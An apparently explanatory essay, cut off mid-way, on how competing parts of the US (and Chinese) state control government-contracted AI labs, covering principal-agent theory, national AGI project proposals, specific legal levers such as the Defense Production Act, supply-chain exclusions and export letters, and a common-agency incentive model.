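# Who controls a government-contracted AI project when parts of the state compete

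## What it means for a state to contract out an AI project

A contracted AI project is advanced AI work that a private lab does for a government under contract. It can be as small as a single purchase, such as a department's licence to use a chatbot, or as large as a national programme to build the most capable AI system in the world. A "lab" here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains leading AI models. Governments have long bought advanced technology under contract, and a familiar worry is that the buyer will not really control the supplier. A less familiar worry is that different parts of the government may want different things from the lab. The president, defense department, intelligence agencies, civilian departments, legislature and courts each hold some power over it.

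### Principals and agents

Social scientists describe such arrangements as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The idea goes back to Ross, whose 1973 definition, as given in the online catalogue of academic theories TheoryHub, is that the principal delegates work and the agent performs it on the principal's behalf. The principal is a person or body entitled to direct the agent and to reward or punish it. A contract fixes what the agent will do, what the principal will pay, and what happens if either falls short.

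A woman who hires a builder to renovate her kitchen cannot watch him all day, and she could not judge the wiring if she did. He would like to finish quickly and cheaply. So she pays in stages, visits the site, and holds back the last tenth of the price until everything works. Each of these is a lever, a specific power over the agent (here, the builder), and the levers partly make up for what she does not know. The problem is worse for an official who buys from an AI lab, because the lab's staff know far more about a new model than almost anyone in government.

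Now suppose that a couple owns the house and has told the builder to act only on instructions they both sign. The couple is a collective principal, meaning a group of parties who must agree among themselves before they direct the agent. Suppose instead that the owner chooses the layout, a bank releases the loan in instalments, and a city inspector can halt the work if the wiring is unsafe. The builder then has multiple principals, who each direct him separately without needing the others' consent.

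In practice, the difference is whether a disagreement is settled before it reaches the builder. A couple who disagree about the tiles settle it before they place the order, so the builder waits, perhaps for months, and then gets one instruction. When the bank wants the job finished by June and the inspector wants a wall torn out, the builder gets both demands and has to decide whom to disappoint. He may also notice that he can tell each of them the other is to blame.

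The United Nations Security Council is a collective principal on a larger scale. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) uses the Council's search for Iraqi weapons as a case of collective delegation. In late 2002 and early 2003, the US government was preparing for war but still had to try to persuade the other members to authorise it.

A national government mixes the two forms. The US Congress is a collective principal, since it can pass a law only when majorities in both chambers agree. But to the lab, Congress is one of several principals, because a department can cancel a purchase and a court can block the cancellation while Congress is still debating.

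### Proposals for a national project

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The programme would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

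The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the government's top priority rating. Suppliers must fill DX orders before other customers' orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work had to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had, and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

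The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named no office to run the AGI programme, referring only to "the executive branch". On export controls, it was more specific. It wanted the president to appoint a senior coordinating official, and it wanted a joint task force with its own budget and staff, including people from Commerce, Defense, State, Treasury, Energy and the intelligence agencies. A year later, the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed merging export control and sanctions offices from several departments, including Commerce, Treasury and State, into one body. The omission for AGI is striking because the commissioners plainly knew that agencies have conflicting aims.

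Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar forecast earlier in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it could resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, rather than outright nationalisation. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. He presented this mainly as a prediction, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

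Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that private companies make components for US nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. In the project he describes, the contractor would possess the finished system. He says this would be an unprecedented degree of privatisation for a technology in the same class as weapons of mass destruction.

Other writers accept a large public programme but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred Apollo, which civilians led in public view. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, or roughly $100 billion today, so the choice between them is largely about who directs the work and who can observe it, rather than cost. Chessen and Martell argued that secret, centralised development would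 concentrate power and make the public lose trust in the technology.

As of December 2026 no single national project exists, though Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true. Agencies buy from several labs under separate contracts, and labs submit new models for government testing under an officially voluntary framework. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, nonetheless called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the phrase as one sign of how common the nuclear comparison has become. Wright's department leads the Genesis Mission, to which federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). But that programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI, and $5 billion is a twentieth of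 one year's spending at the Apollo rate.

### The case for one leading project, and the single actor inside it

The proposals rest on an argument that the world will get through the arrival of AGI more safely if one well-secured project is clearly ahead. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most careful version of this argument, although it ends up leaning against centralising AGI development in the West.

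One argument for a single Western project is that it would have no Western rival to race. Safety work takes time, and a lab that fears its rivals will be tempted to skimp on it. That temptation is most dangerous after AI matches humans but before it far exceeds them, when a pause would be most valuable. Pooling Western computing power might also widen the lead over China, which would give the project more time to stop and check its work. A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into than several would, and it would probably get the government's best protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner also thinks systems this powerful should answer to a government rather than a chief executive.

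Each of these points has a reply, and Forethought gives most of them. China might respond to a merger by speeding up and by trying harder to steal the weights. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and teams inside it could still race one another. Regulation might calm the racing between separate labs without any merger. The deciding issue for Forethought is power. With one project, no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Checks written into the project's charter would be policy, which a government can drop more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought's best guess, held with very little confidence, is that centralising is probably harmful on balance.

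Both sides of this debate mostly treat the government as one decision-maker. Forethought's diagrams show the US government as a single centre of power. The note argues that fewer projects would mean closer integration with the state, since all projects must share one president. It does consider a bad version of the project in which a small group with great influence in government holds unchecked power, but it leaves open which other offices could stop that group.

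The gap matters to the argument for a single project because a long lead makes the world safer only if somebody can decide to use it for a pause. Suppose the defense secretary wants to press on, the civilian testers want three more months, and the president has not chosen between them. The project then either loses its lead while they argue or carries on because nobody has the authority to stop it. Merging the labs removes the rivalry between companies but not the rivalry between departments, which it may worsen by giving them one very large prize to fight over.

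Aschenbrenner's version has a further difficulty, because it needs the state to be both united and divided. He wants a government project because somebody will have to make hard calls every week, as in a war, and making them quickly requires a state that acts as one body. He also trusts the government more than the labs because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries, but those restraints work only because the state is divided. He does not settle how united or divided the project should be, and he says that almost no one has worked on what its chain of command or its checks and balances would look like.

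The comparison with nuclear weapons makes it easier to miss the assumption that the government is a single actor. A US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, so the government is a single actor for that one decision. No comparable rule gives one official the final say over a contracted AI project. Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, and she also applies the warning to the heads of AI companies.

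### Allison's three models

Political scientists have long known about this problem. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most people, including experts, explain foreign policy by asking what a nation was trying to achieve. In his example, the Soviet Union was then spending heavily on missile defences while seeming to seek better relations with the United States, and commentators wanted to know what single purpose could explain both. Allison pointed out that this is puzzling only to someone who assumes that one consistent mind chose both policies.

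He called that assumption Model I, in which the nation has one set of goals, sees one set of options and makes one estimate of each option's consequences. In Model II, government action is the output of large organisations following standard procedures, so an agency's existing routines are the best guide to what it will do. In Model III, action results from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things, and the outcome may be something none of them intended.

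Allison explained the difference by imagining someone who watches a chess game on a screen and can't see who makes the moves. The observer would naturally assume at first that one player is following a plan. After several games, the moves might fit better with a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or the black rook might make a move that loses black a knight and gains the team nothing, but leaves the rook as the chief guardian of the palace on its side of the board. That would suggest several players who share the pieces and bargain over them.

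Graham Allison deliberately chose the Cuban missile crisis because a small group of men made the decisions under a threat to the nation's survival, which is about as close as a government comes to being one rational actor. If routines and bargaining shaped events even then, an analyst should expect them to shape other government decisions too. This is a reason to doubt that the stakes of AGI will make the state act as one.

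Suppose one department bans a lab's AI model as a security danger in the same month that an intelligence agency extends its own use of it. (Anthropic faced conflicting demands from parts of the US government in 2026.) Someone using Model I will look for a strategy behind both decisions, and may conclude that the government is pressuring the lab for better terms. On a Model II reading, the two offices followed separate procedures that didn't require them to consult each other. On a Model III reading, officials are still fighting over the lab. The lab might sensibly offer concessions in the first case, bring the two offices together in the second, or wait to see who wins in the third.

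Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book failed to explain the crisis. The models are safer to use as a set of questions about a puzzling decision than as a theory for predicting decisions, which a formal model of incentives does better.

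### Three failures to check for

When the government consists of several principals, control of the project can fail in ways that are easy to miss if the government is treated as a single actor. The simplest failure is contradictory orders, where two offices with real authority make demands that the lab cannot meet together. It matters whether each office can enforce its demand, because an order from an office that cannot pay, inspect or punish the lab is closer to a request.

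An agent plays its principals off against each other when it uses their disagreement to escape an order or gain better terms. A builder does this by telling the bank that the inspector is causing the delay and telling the inspector that the bank will not pay for the repair. It is harder to spot when the agent is a lab, because any contractor may lawfully sue an agency or complain to Congress. A complaint alone therefore proves little unless the lab used the disagreement to escape an order or gain better terms.

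A faction captures the project when a small group of officials controls it and the rest of the state can neither see what they are doing nor stop them. The usual cautionary example is the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any successor. A captured project may look well run from inside the lab, because its orders are clear and come from one place. Putting a single office in charge to end contradictory orders can therefore make capture easier, unless someone outside that office can still see the work and halt it.

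## Listing who can direct, pay, inspect, stop or punish the lab

A list of principals should start from what the lab needs rather than from the government's organisation chart. An AI lab needs customers, investors, computing power, skilled staff (many of them foreign citizens) and the freedom to release its models. Anyone in government who can supply or withhold one of these has power over the lab and belongs on the list.

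The next step is to write down the legal basis for each power, how fast it works, whether outsiders can see it being used, and who can reverse it. Speed determines who controls the lab until a dispute is resolved. If a department can shut off a model in an afternoon and a court needs six weeks to review the order, the department controls the model for those six weeks, however the court rules. Visibility matters because Congress and the courts cannot correct an order they don't know about.

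Another useful test is whether the office could act tomorrow if others objected. An office that needs someone else's signature is part of a collective principal for that power, and this can change with little notice. Until December 2024, the defense secretary could exclude a supplier as a security danger only after two of his senior officials jointly recommended it. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* show that Congress then dropped that condition. He now has to consult only "procurement or other relevant officials".

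These are the main powers the US government has over a contracted AI project. The times are approximate and assume that the office has already decided to act.

| Who holds it | Lever and legal basis | Speed | Can outsiders see it? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Orders to agencies; firing officials (Constitution, Article II) | Same day | Usually, though some orders have classified parts | The president; courts; Congress, by law |
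| President, who delegates to departments | Priority orders (Defense Production Act, Title I) | Days to weeks | Seldom | The department; the president; courts; Congress, by letting the Act lapse |
| Defense Department | Contract terms and cancellation (procurement law) | Weeks to negotiate, a day to cancel | Partly; many terms stay private | The department; the president |
| Defense Department | Excluding a supplier from national security systems (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Days | Congress gets a notice; the department may hide its reasons | The department; the president; courts, within limits |
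| Head of any executive agency | Excluding a supplier of information technology (41 U.S.C. 4713) | A month or more; days if urgent | The supplier and Congress get notices | The agency; the president; one appeals court |
| NSA | Security rules and test methods for national security systems; its own purchases | Weeks to months | Rarely | Defense secretary; the president |
| Other intelligence agencies | Purchases; their own power to exclude suppliers | Days | Rarely | The agency head; the president |
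| Commerce Department | "Is-informed" letters (Export Control Reform Act) | Hours | Only if someone discloses the letter | Commerce; the president; perhaps courts |
| Treasury Department | Review of foreign investment; sanctions | Months for a review, a day for sanctions | Reviews are confidential; sanctions are public | Treasury; the president; courts, within limits |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas and lawsuits (FTC Act) | Weeks for documents, years for a judgment | Subpoenas rarely; lawsuits yes | The commission; courts |
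| Congress | Laws and appropriations | Months | Mostly | Congress, with the president or over his veto |
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas and hearings | Weeks, or far longer if the witness resists | Mostly | The committee; courts |
| Courts | Blocking an order; awarding money | Days for a temporary block, years for a final ruling | Mostly | Higher courts; sometimes Congress |

Treasury is the easiest to overlook because it has no obvious connection to AI models. The Treasury secretary chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments in US companies, and the president can block a deal on the committee's advice. A lab seeking billions of dollars from a Gulf state's investment fund may therefore need Treasury's goodwill more than the Pentagon's.

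Many of these offices are agents as well as principals. The NSA, for example, is part of the Defense Department and answers to the defense secretary, but it also works under the director of national intelligence (DNI), who oversees all the intelligence agencies. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text for law students, asks whether agencies can play Congress and the president off against each other to escape oversight by both. A lab may therefore be taking orders from an office that is itself escaping oversight.

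### Contract terms and the June 2026 memorandum

The state controls the lab most directly through the contract. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of his department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, Lawfare reported. Under such a clause, the lab cannot forbid a use that the law allows, even if its own usage rules are stricter.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, extended this approach to all the security agencies. It orders them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a large shift in power, because a lab that runs a model on its own computers can normally retrain, restrict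 or switch off the model whenever it likes.

However, the memorandum does not specify which office gives the approval. Suppose a lab finds that a model already in military use can be tricked into leaking secrets, and wants to patch it. The NSA and a military commander both speak for the federal government, but the NSA might want the patch installed tonight, while a commander in the middle of an operation might want the model left unchanged until the operation ends.

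The enforcement clause divides authority more openly. The defense secretary, the DNI and the heads of other agencies with national security systems must each, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The clause also covers subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the policy's broad principles to become contract requirements, which would give officials more definite terms to enforce.

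Each agency head can also waive the rule for up to a year at a time where national security requires it, and must report the waiver within 30 days to two White House advisers. One agency may therefore keep a lab that another has just dropped, and the White House may not learn of it until a month later. The memorandum does not require the agencies to consult each other first.

Other parts of the memorandum give agencies more contact with the labs. Defense, Energy, the DNI and the NSA are to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, which may include vetting staff and staging joint mock attacks. Agencies must coordinate these approaches only "when practicable". The DNI and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, are also to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Two provisions strengthen the government's position as a buyer.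 Agencies must speed up purchases from several vendors, so that no single lab becomes indispensable, and a classified annex, due within 90 days, covers matters that outsiders will not see.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII provides for voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives the government can call into service.

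The president can use Title I only if they consider it necessary or appropriate for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the material must also be scarce and essential, and the government must be unable to meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

The Defense Production Act is easy to apply if the Pentagon wants computing time on a model that the lab already sells. A priority order puts the Pentagon's request ahead of other customers' orders, much as it would for steel. The Act is harder to apply if the Pentagon wants the lab to train a different model with fewer safety limits, because that product does not exist and the lab does not want to make it. Rozenshtein (2026), writing the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer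 depends on what the government is demanding, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. An expert told Courthouse News that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

Title II of the Act allowed the government to requisition property until Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving powers can make a lab serve the government before its other customers, but they are poorly suited to taking the lab over.

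Congress also controls the Act through its expiry date. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but can arguably keep placing orders under old ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the next expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare an emergency quickly but must do so publicly.

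The section of the Defense Production Act that authorizes foreign investment reviews never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Treasury can therefore keep using those reviews during a lapse that suspends the Pentagon's power under the Act.

### The two supply-chain statutes

A supply-chain risk designation can rest on either of two statutes, and the Defense Department invoked both against Anthropic in 2026. The statutes are similar but differ in whom they cover and how much warning the supplier gets.

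Only the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use 10 U.S.C. 3252 to exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify committees of Congress. The secretary does not have to give the supplier a hearing. If the secretary decides to limit disclosure of the reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the action in a bid protest, the usual way to contest a procurement decision.

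That statute defines risk in terms of what "an adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a system. According to Just Security, the Pentagon was very unlikely to meet the statute's requirements in Anthropic's case, because both sides agreed that their dispute was over terms of use.

The head of any executive agency can use 41 U.S.C. 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, to exclude a supplier. The statute covers almost all information technology, including cloud services. Its definition of risk covers what "any person" might do, so a domestic company with no link to a foreign power fits more easily. The procedure is slower because the agency's acquisition chief and information chief must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the supplier has 30 days to reply before the agency head decides.

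An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act before sending the notice, but must tell Congress within seven days of acting. The 30 days therefore protect a supplier only when the agency head does not find the matter urgent. The agency must review its decisions every year, and the power ends in 2033. A supplier's main route to court under Title 41 of the U.S. Code is a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

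Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier from certain purchases and bar contractors from using it as a subcontractor on them. Neither gives the agency a general power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the lab. The 2018 law behind 4713 also allows broader exclusion orders that reach well beyond the supplier. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a contractor that finds it has used a banned product must report this within three business days and send a plan for fixing it within ten.

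Intelligence agencies have a similar power under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which their heads use in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The government therefore has at least three legal ways to find that a lab is dangerous, and an official using one is not bound by findings made under the others.

### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, normally through published rules. It can also send a company a letter "informing" it that particular exports need a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule usually needs. Commerce has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

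In June 2026, it sent one to Anthropic about two AI models, and the company switched them off worldwide within hours. No other power in the table has affected a lab so quickly. The legal basis was still not public three days later.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two grounds in the letter. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

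Commerce's more novel legal step was to treat remote use of a model as an export. A customer who types a question into a chatbot never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had held that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power. The letter therefore has a weak legal basis but gives Commerce strong leverage, since a company that needs its product back within days may gain little from a good legal argument.

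### Subpoenas and appropriations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can subpoena documents and testimony that a lab would otherwise keep private, even if the FTC is not a customer. If the lab refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC was using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive practices,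 not a law specific to AI. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. A consumer agency might therefore influence the same safeguards that the Pentagon wants to influence through its contracts.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, but if a witness keeps refusing to comply, they usually have to go to court or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Prosecution depends on the executive branch, which the committee may be investigating.

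Appropriations constrain the department more than the lab. No agency can spend money that Congress has not provided, and Congress can attach conditions. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding law of September 2026 keeps most programmes at the previous year's level until December 11 and bars the Defense Department from starting new production. An official who wanted to launch a very large AI programme that autumn would have had trouble paying for it, even with the president's strong support. Congress's power over funding is much weaker against a lab that earns most of its income from private customers and can keep building without government money.

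### Power on paper and power in use

An office may hold a strong legal power over a lab but depend on the lab too much to use it. The Defense Department could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancel its contracts, but until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* recounts that when Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology immediately, he also allowed departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. The lab has leverage over its customer until the customer has replaced the lab's technology.

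An office can also get its way without any legal power. Mayer Brown describes another AI developer that, at the government's request, first released its new models in June 2026 only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. No law required this. The company presumably knew about Commerce's order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the example set by such an order may be more useful to the government than the order itself.

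The table would therefore be more useful if each row also recorded when the office last used the lever and what expense or risk the office would take on by using it. An old power that no official has tried on an AI company deserves somewhat less weight, because the first attempt will probably end in court. A request that an office can make with little expense or risk deserves more weight if the office controls something the lab will need next month.

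### How far the president can settle disputes

The president can in principle end a dispute between two departments by ordering one to give way and firing anyone who refuses. Until 2026, the main exceptions were independent commissions such as the FTC, whose five members the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes. The majority held that these are executive powers, and that the president must be able to remove at will the officials who exercise them.

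The president can probably now fire the members of dozens of other commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court exempted the Federal Reserve in a separate case the same day, and it did not settle whether the president can directly fire lower officials whom a department head appoints. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the wording of the *Slaughter* ruling was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

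The FTC is therefore no longer independent in the way it was. It still has its own staff and statutes, and can still subpoena a lab without warning. But the commissioners now know that the president can dismiss them if they refuse to stop investigating a contractor he favours. He could also press them to pursue a contractor that has annoyed him.

Firing officials is still a clumsy way to coordinate agencies. It can settle only disputes that reach the president, and most never will. Firing a senior official also leaves a vacancy, and the Senate must confirm a permanent successor. Many statutes assign a decision to a specific official and require that official to make particular findings. The president can replace a defense secretary who won't sign a designation, but the new secretary must still put the same findings in writing, and a court may ask what supports them. NSPM-11 leaves intact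 the authority the law gives each department head.

Congress could make commissions harder for the president to control without protecting their members from being fired. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of sitting members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Either rule would slow down the commission as well as the president.

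A president may also prefer not to settle a dispute. If Commerce is threatening a lab while the NSA is courting it, he can wait to see which approach works and then take credit for it. Allison's Model III, which explains policy as the result of bargaining among officials, fits a president who could end the bargaining but gains from letting it continue.

### A shorter list for China

Scholars of China's bureaucracy have long described a state that, like the United States, is not a single actor. *Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) examined decisions about energy projects and found authority below the top leadership so divided that ministries and provinces had to bargain for one another's consent, a pattern scholars call "fragmented authoritarianism". Rank explains much of this. Ministries and provinces have the same rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other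 binding orders, so a dispute between them has to go up to someone senior to both.

| Who holds it | Main levers over an AI lab | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership | Sets policy; appoints and disciplines officials | Nobody outside the leadership |
| Economic and technology ministries | Research money, subsidies, industrial plans | The State Council (the cabinet); Party leadership |
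| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Security assessment and registration of public AI services; penalties | Party leadership |
| Military | Contracts and secrecy rules | The Central Military Commission, which the Party leader chairs |

A lab with a public chatbot deals most often with China's internet regulator. The regulator is the working office of a Party commission, which gives it more weight than its formal rank suggests. Even so, it issued the country's 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security, and the final version was milder than the regulator's first draft. The rules exempt models that a lab does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover a system built only for the military.

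Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, describes how, under this structure, regulators leave technology companies alone while the leadership wants growth. When the leadership signals displeasure, agencies rush to show their zeal, and enforcement becomes extremely harsh, easing only after it does damage. In July 2021 the internet regulator opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and a year later fined it about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion.

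A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the courts answer to the Party, and the company cannot sue the Party bodies that make the most important decisions. The national legislature approves the budget but does not use it to restrain the leadership. A lab that receives conflicting orders therefore has nobody outside the hierarchy to appeal to. It can look for a patron, perhaps a provincial government that wants a local champion, or stall until someone senior decides.

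In a system like China's, contradictory orders should be easier to end because everyone accepts who has the last word, but capture by a faction is harder to stop. In Washington, an official who took over an AI project would still have to worry about a judge, a hostile committee chair and a newspaper with the court filings. In Beijing, no outside body could halt the project if the faction included the top leader. A faction that didn't include the leader would mainly have to keep the leader from finding out.

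## Predicting how a lab responds to several masters

Knowing what each office could do to a lab is not enough to predict what the lab will do when several offices use their powers at once. Economists study this problem as common agency, in which one agent receives separate incentives from several principals. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the general model. In one of its examples, several levels of government tax a firm separately, and each also tries to influence how much the firm pollutes.

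In the model, the principals see the agent's results but not its actions. Each principal announces, without consulting the others, what reward it will give for each possible result. The agent adds up the offers and does whatever suits it best. A reward can be anything the agent values, so for a lab it includes contract money, a quick export licence or the end of an investigation.

Economists call an arrangement delegated common agency when the agent can accept one principal's offer and refuse another's, and intrinsic common agency when it must deal with all of them or leave the business. An AI lab is in both positions, since it can turn down a Pentagon contract but cannot opt out of the Commerce Department's export controls.

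Bernheim and Whinston found that separate principals do not overpay for the action they end up with. Any principal can cancel out the others' offers by adjusting its own, so if the combined offer were wasteful, one of them would gain by changing it. But they often end up with the wrong action. Separate principals can be sure of doing as well as a united one only if the united one would lose nothing by being unable to watch the agent. That is true if the agent does not mind risk, does not care which action it takes, or already prefers what the principals jointly want. Otherwise they generally do worse. Divided control therefore adds to the losses a buyer already suffers when it cannot see what its contractor is doing.

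### Why more principals mean weaker incentives

A simpler version of the model, in which pay rises linearly with results, shows how large the loss might be. Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, traces this version to an unpublished 1988 paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom that covered two principals. Avinash Dixit, in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997), extended it to any number of principals and used it to explain why incentives in government are usually weak.

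Suppose a lab puts effort e into government work. The government sees only a measured result, which equals e plus random noise with variance σ². It pays the lab a fixed fee plus a rate α for each unit of the result. Effort costs the lab ½ce², so c determines how fast the cost of extra effort rises. If r measures the lab's aversion to risk, its uncertain income is worth ½rα²σ² less to it than a certain income with the same average.

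The lab chooses its effort e to maximize αe − ½ce², which gives e = α/c, so doubling the pay rate α doubles the effort.

Now take a single principal that gains b from each unit of effort. The fixed fee only divides the gains between principal and lab, so the principal picks the rate that makes their total gain largest:

bα/c − ½rσ²α² − α²/(2c)

The best rate is α = b/(1 + r·c·σ²). If there were no noise, or if the lab did not mind risk, the principal would pass on the full value b. It sets a lower rate because the lab demands a higher fixed fee to accept an uncertain income.

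With n principals, let principal i gain bᵢ from each unit of effort and pay rate αᵢ, while α now stands for all the rates added together. Each principal takes the others' rates as given. If it raises its own rate, the lab works harder and also collects more from the other principals, so principal i can offer a lower fixed fee. Its best choice works out as:

αᵢ = bᵢ − r·c·σ²·α

Every principal subtracts the same amount from its own benefit. Adding up all n equations, with b now the principals' combined benefit, gives:

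α = b/(1 + n·r·c·σ²)

Effort falls as if the lab's risk aversion were multiplied by the number of principals, so four separate principals get the same effort as one principal would from a lab four times as risk-averse. With b = 1 and r·c·σ² = 0.5, the total pay rate is 0.67 for one principal, 0.50 for two and 0.33 for four. Four equal principals each gain 0.25 from a unit of effort but pay only about 0.08 for it. A principal that raises its rate has to compensate the lab for all of the extra risk, while the other principals share the benefit of the extra work.

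The total gain falls proportionally less than the lab's effort, because the last units of effort were barely worth the risk the lab took on to supply them. Going from one principal to two reduces the gain by a modest 6 percent or so, but going from one to four halves the lab's effort and causes a more serious loss of a quarter of the gain.

The formula compares the same offices acting separately and together, so it isn't a general warning against giving new offices a say. If a second office that also gains 1 from each unit of effort joins the first, b rises to 2 and the total rate rises from 0.67 to 1.00, though the two would have set 1.33 if they had acted together.

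Measurement noise matters as much as the number of principals. If r·c·σ² is only 0.05, the rate falls from 0.95 with one principal to 0.83 with four. Offices therefore lose little by acting separately when they reward something easy to measure, such as delivery dates, but much more when they want something hard to measure, such as a model that never deceives its users. Four principals who cut the noise variance to a quarter would restore the incentive that one principal gave before, so investing in better tests may be an alternative to merging offices.

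### Two agencies that want different work

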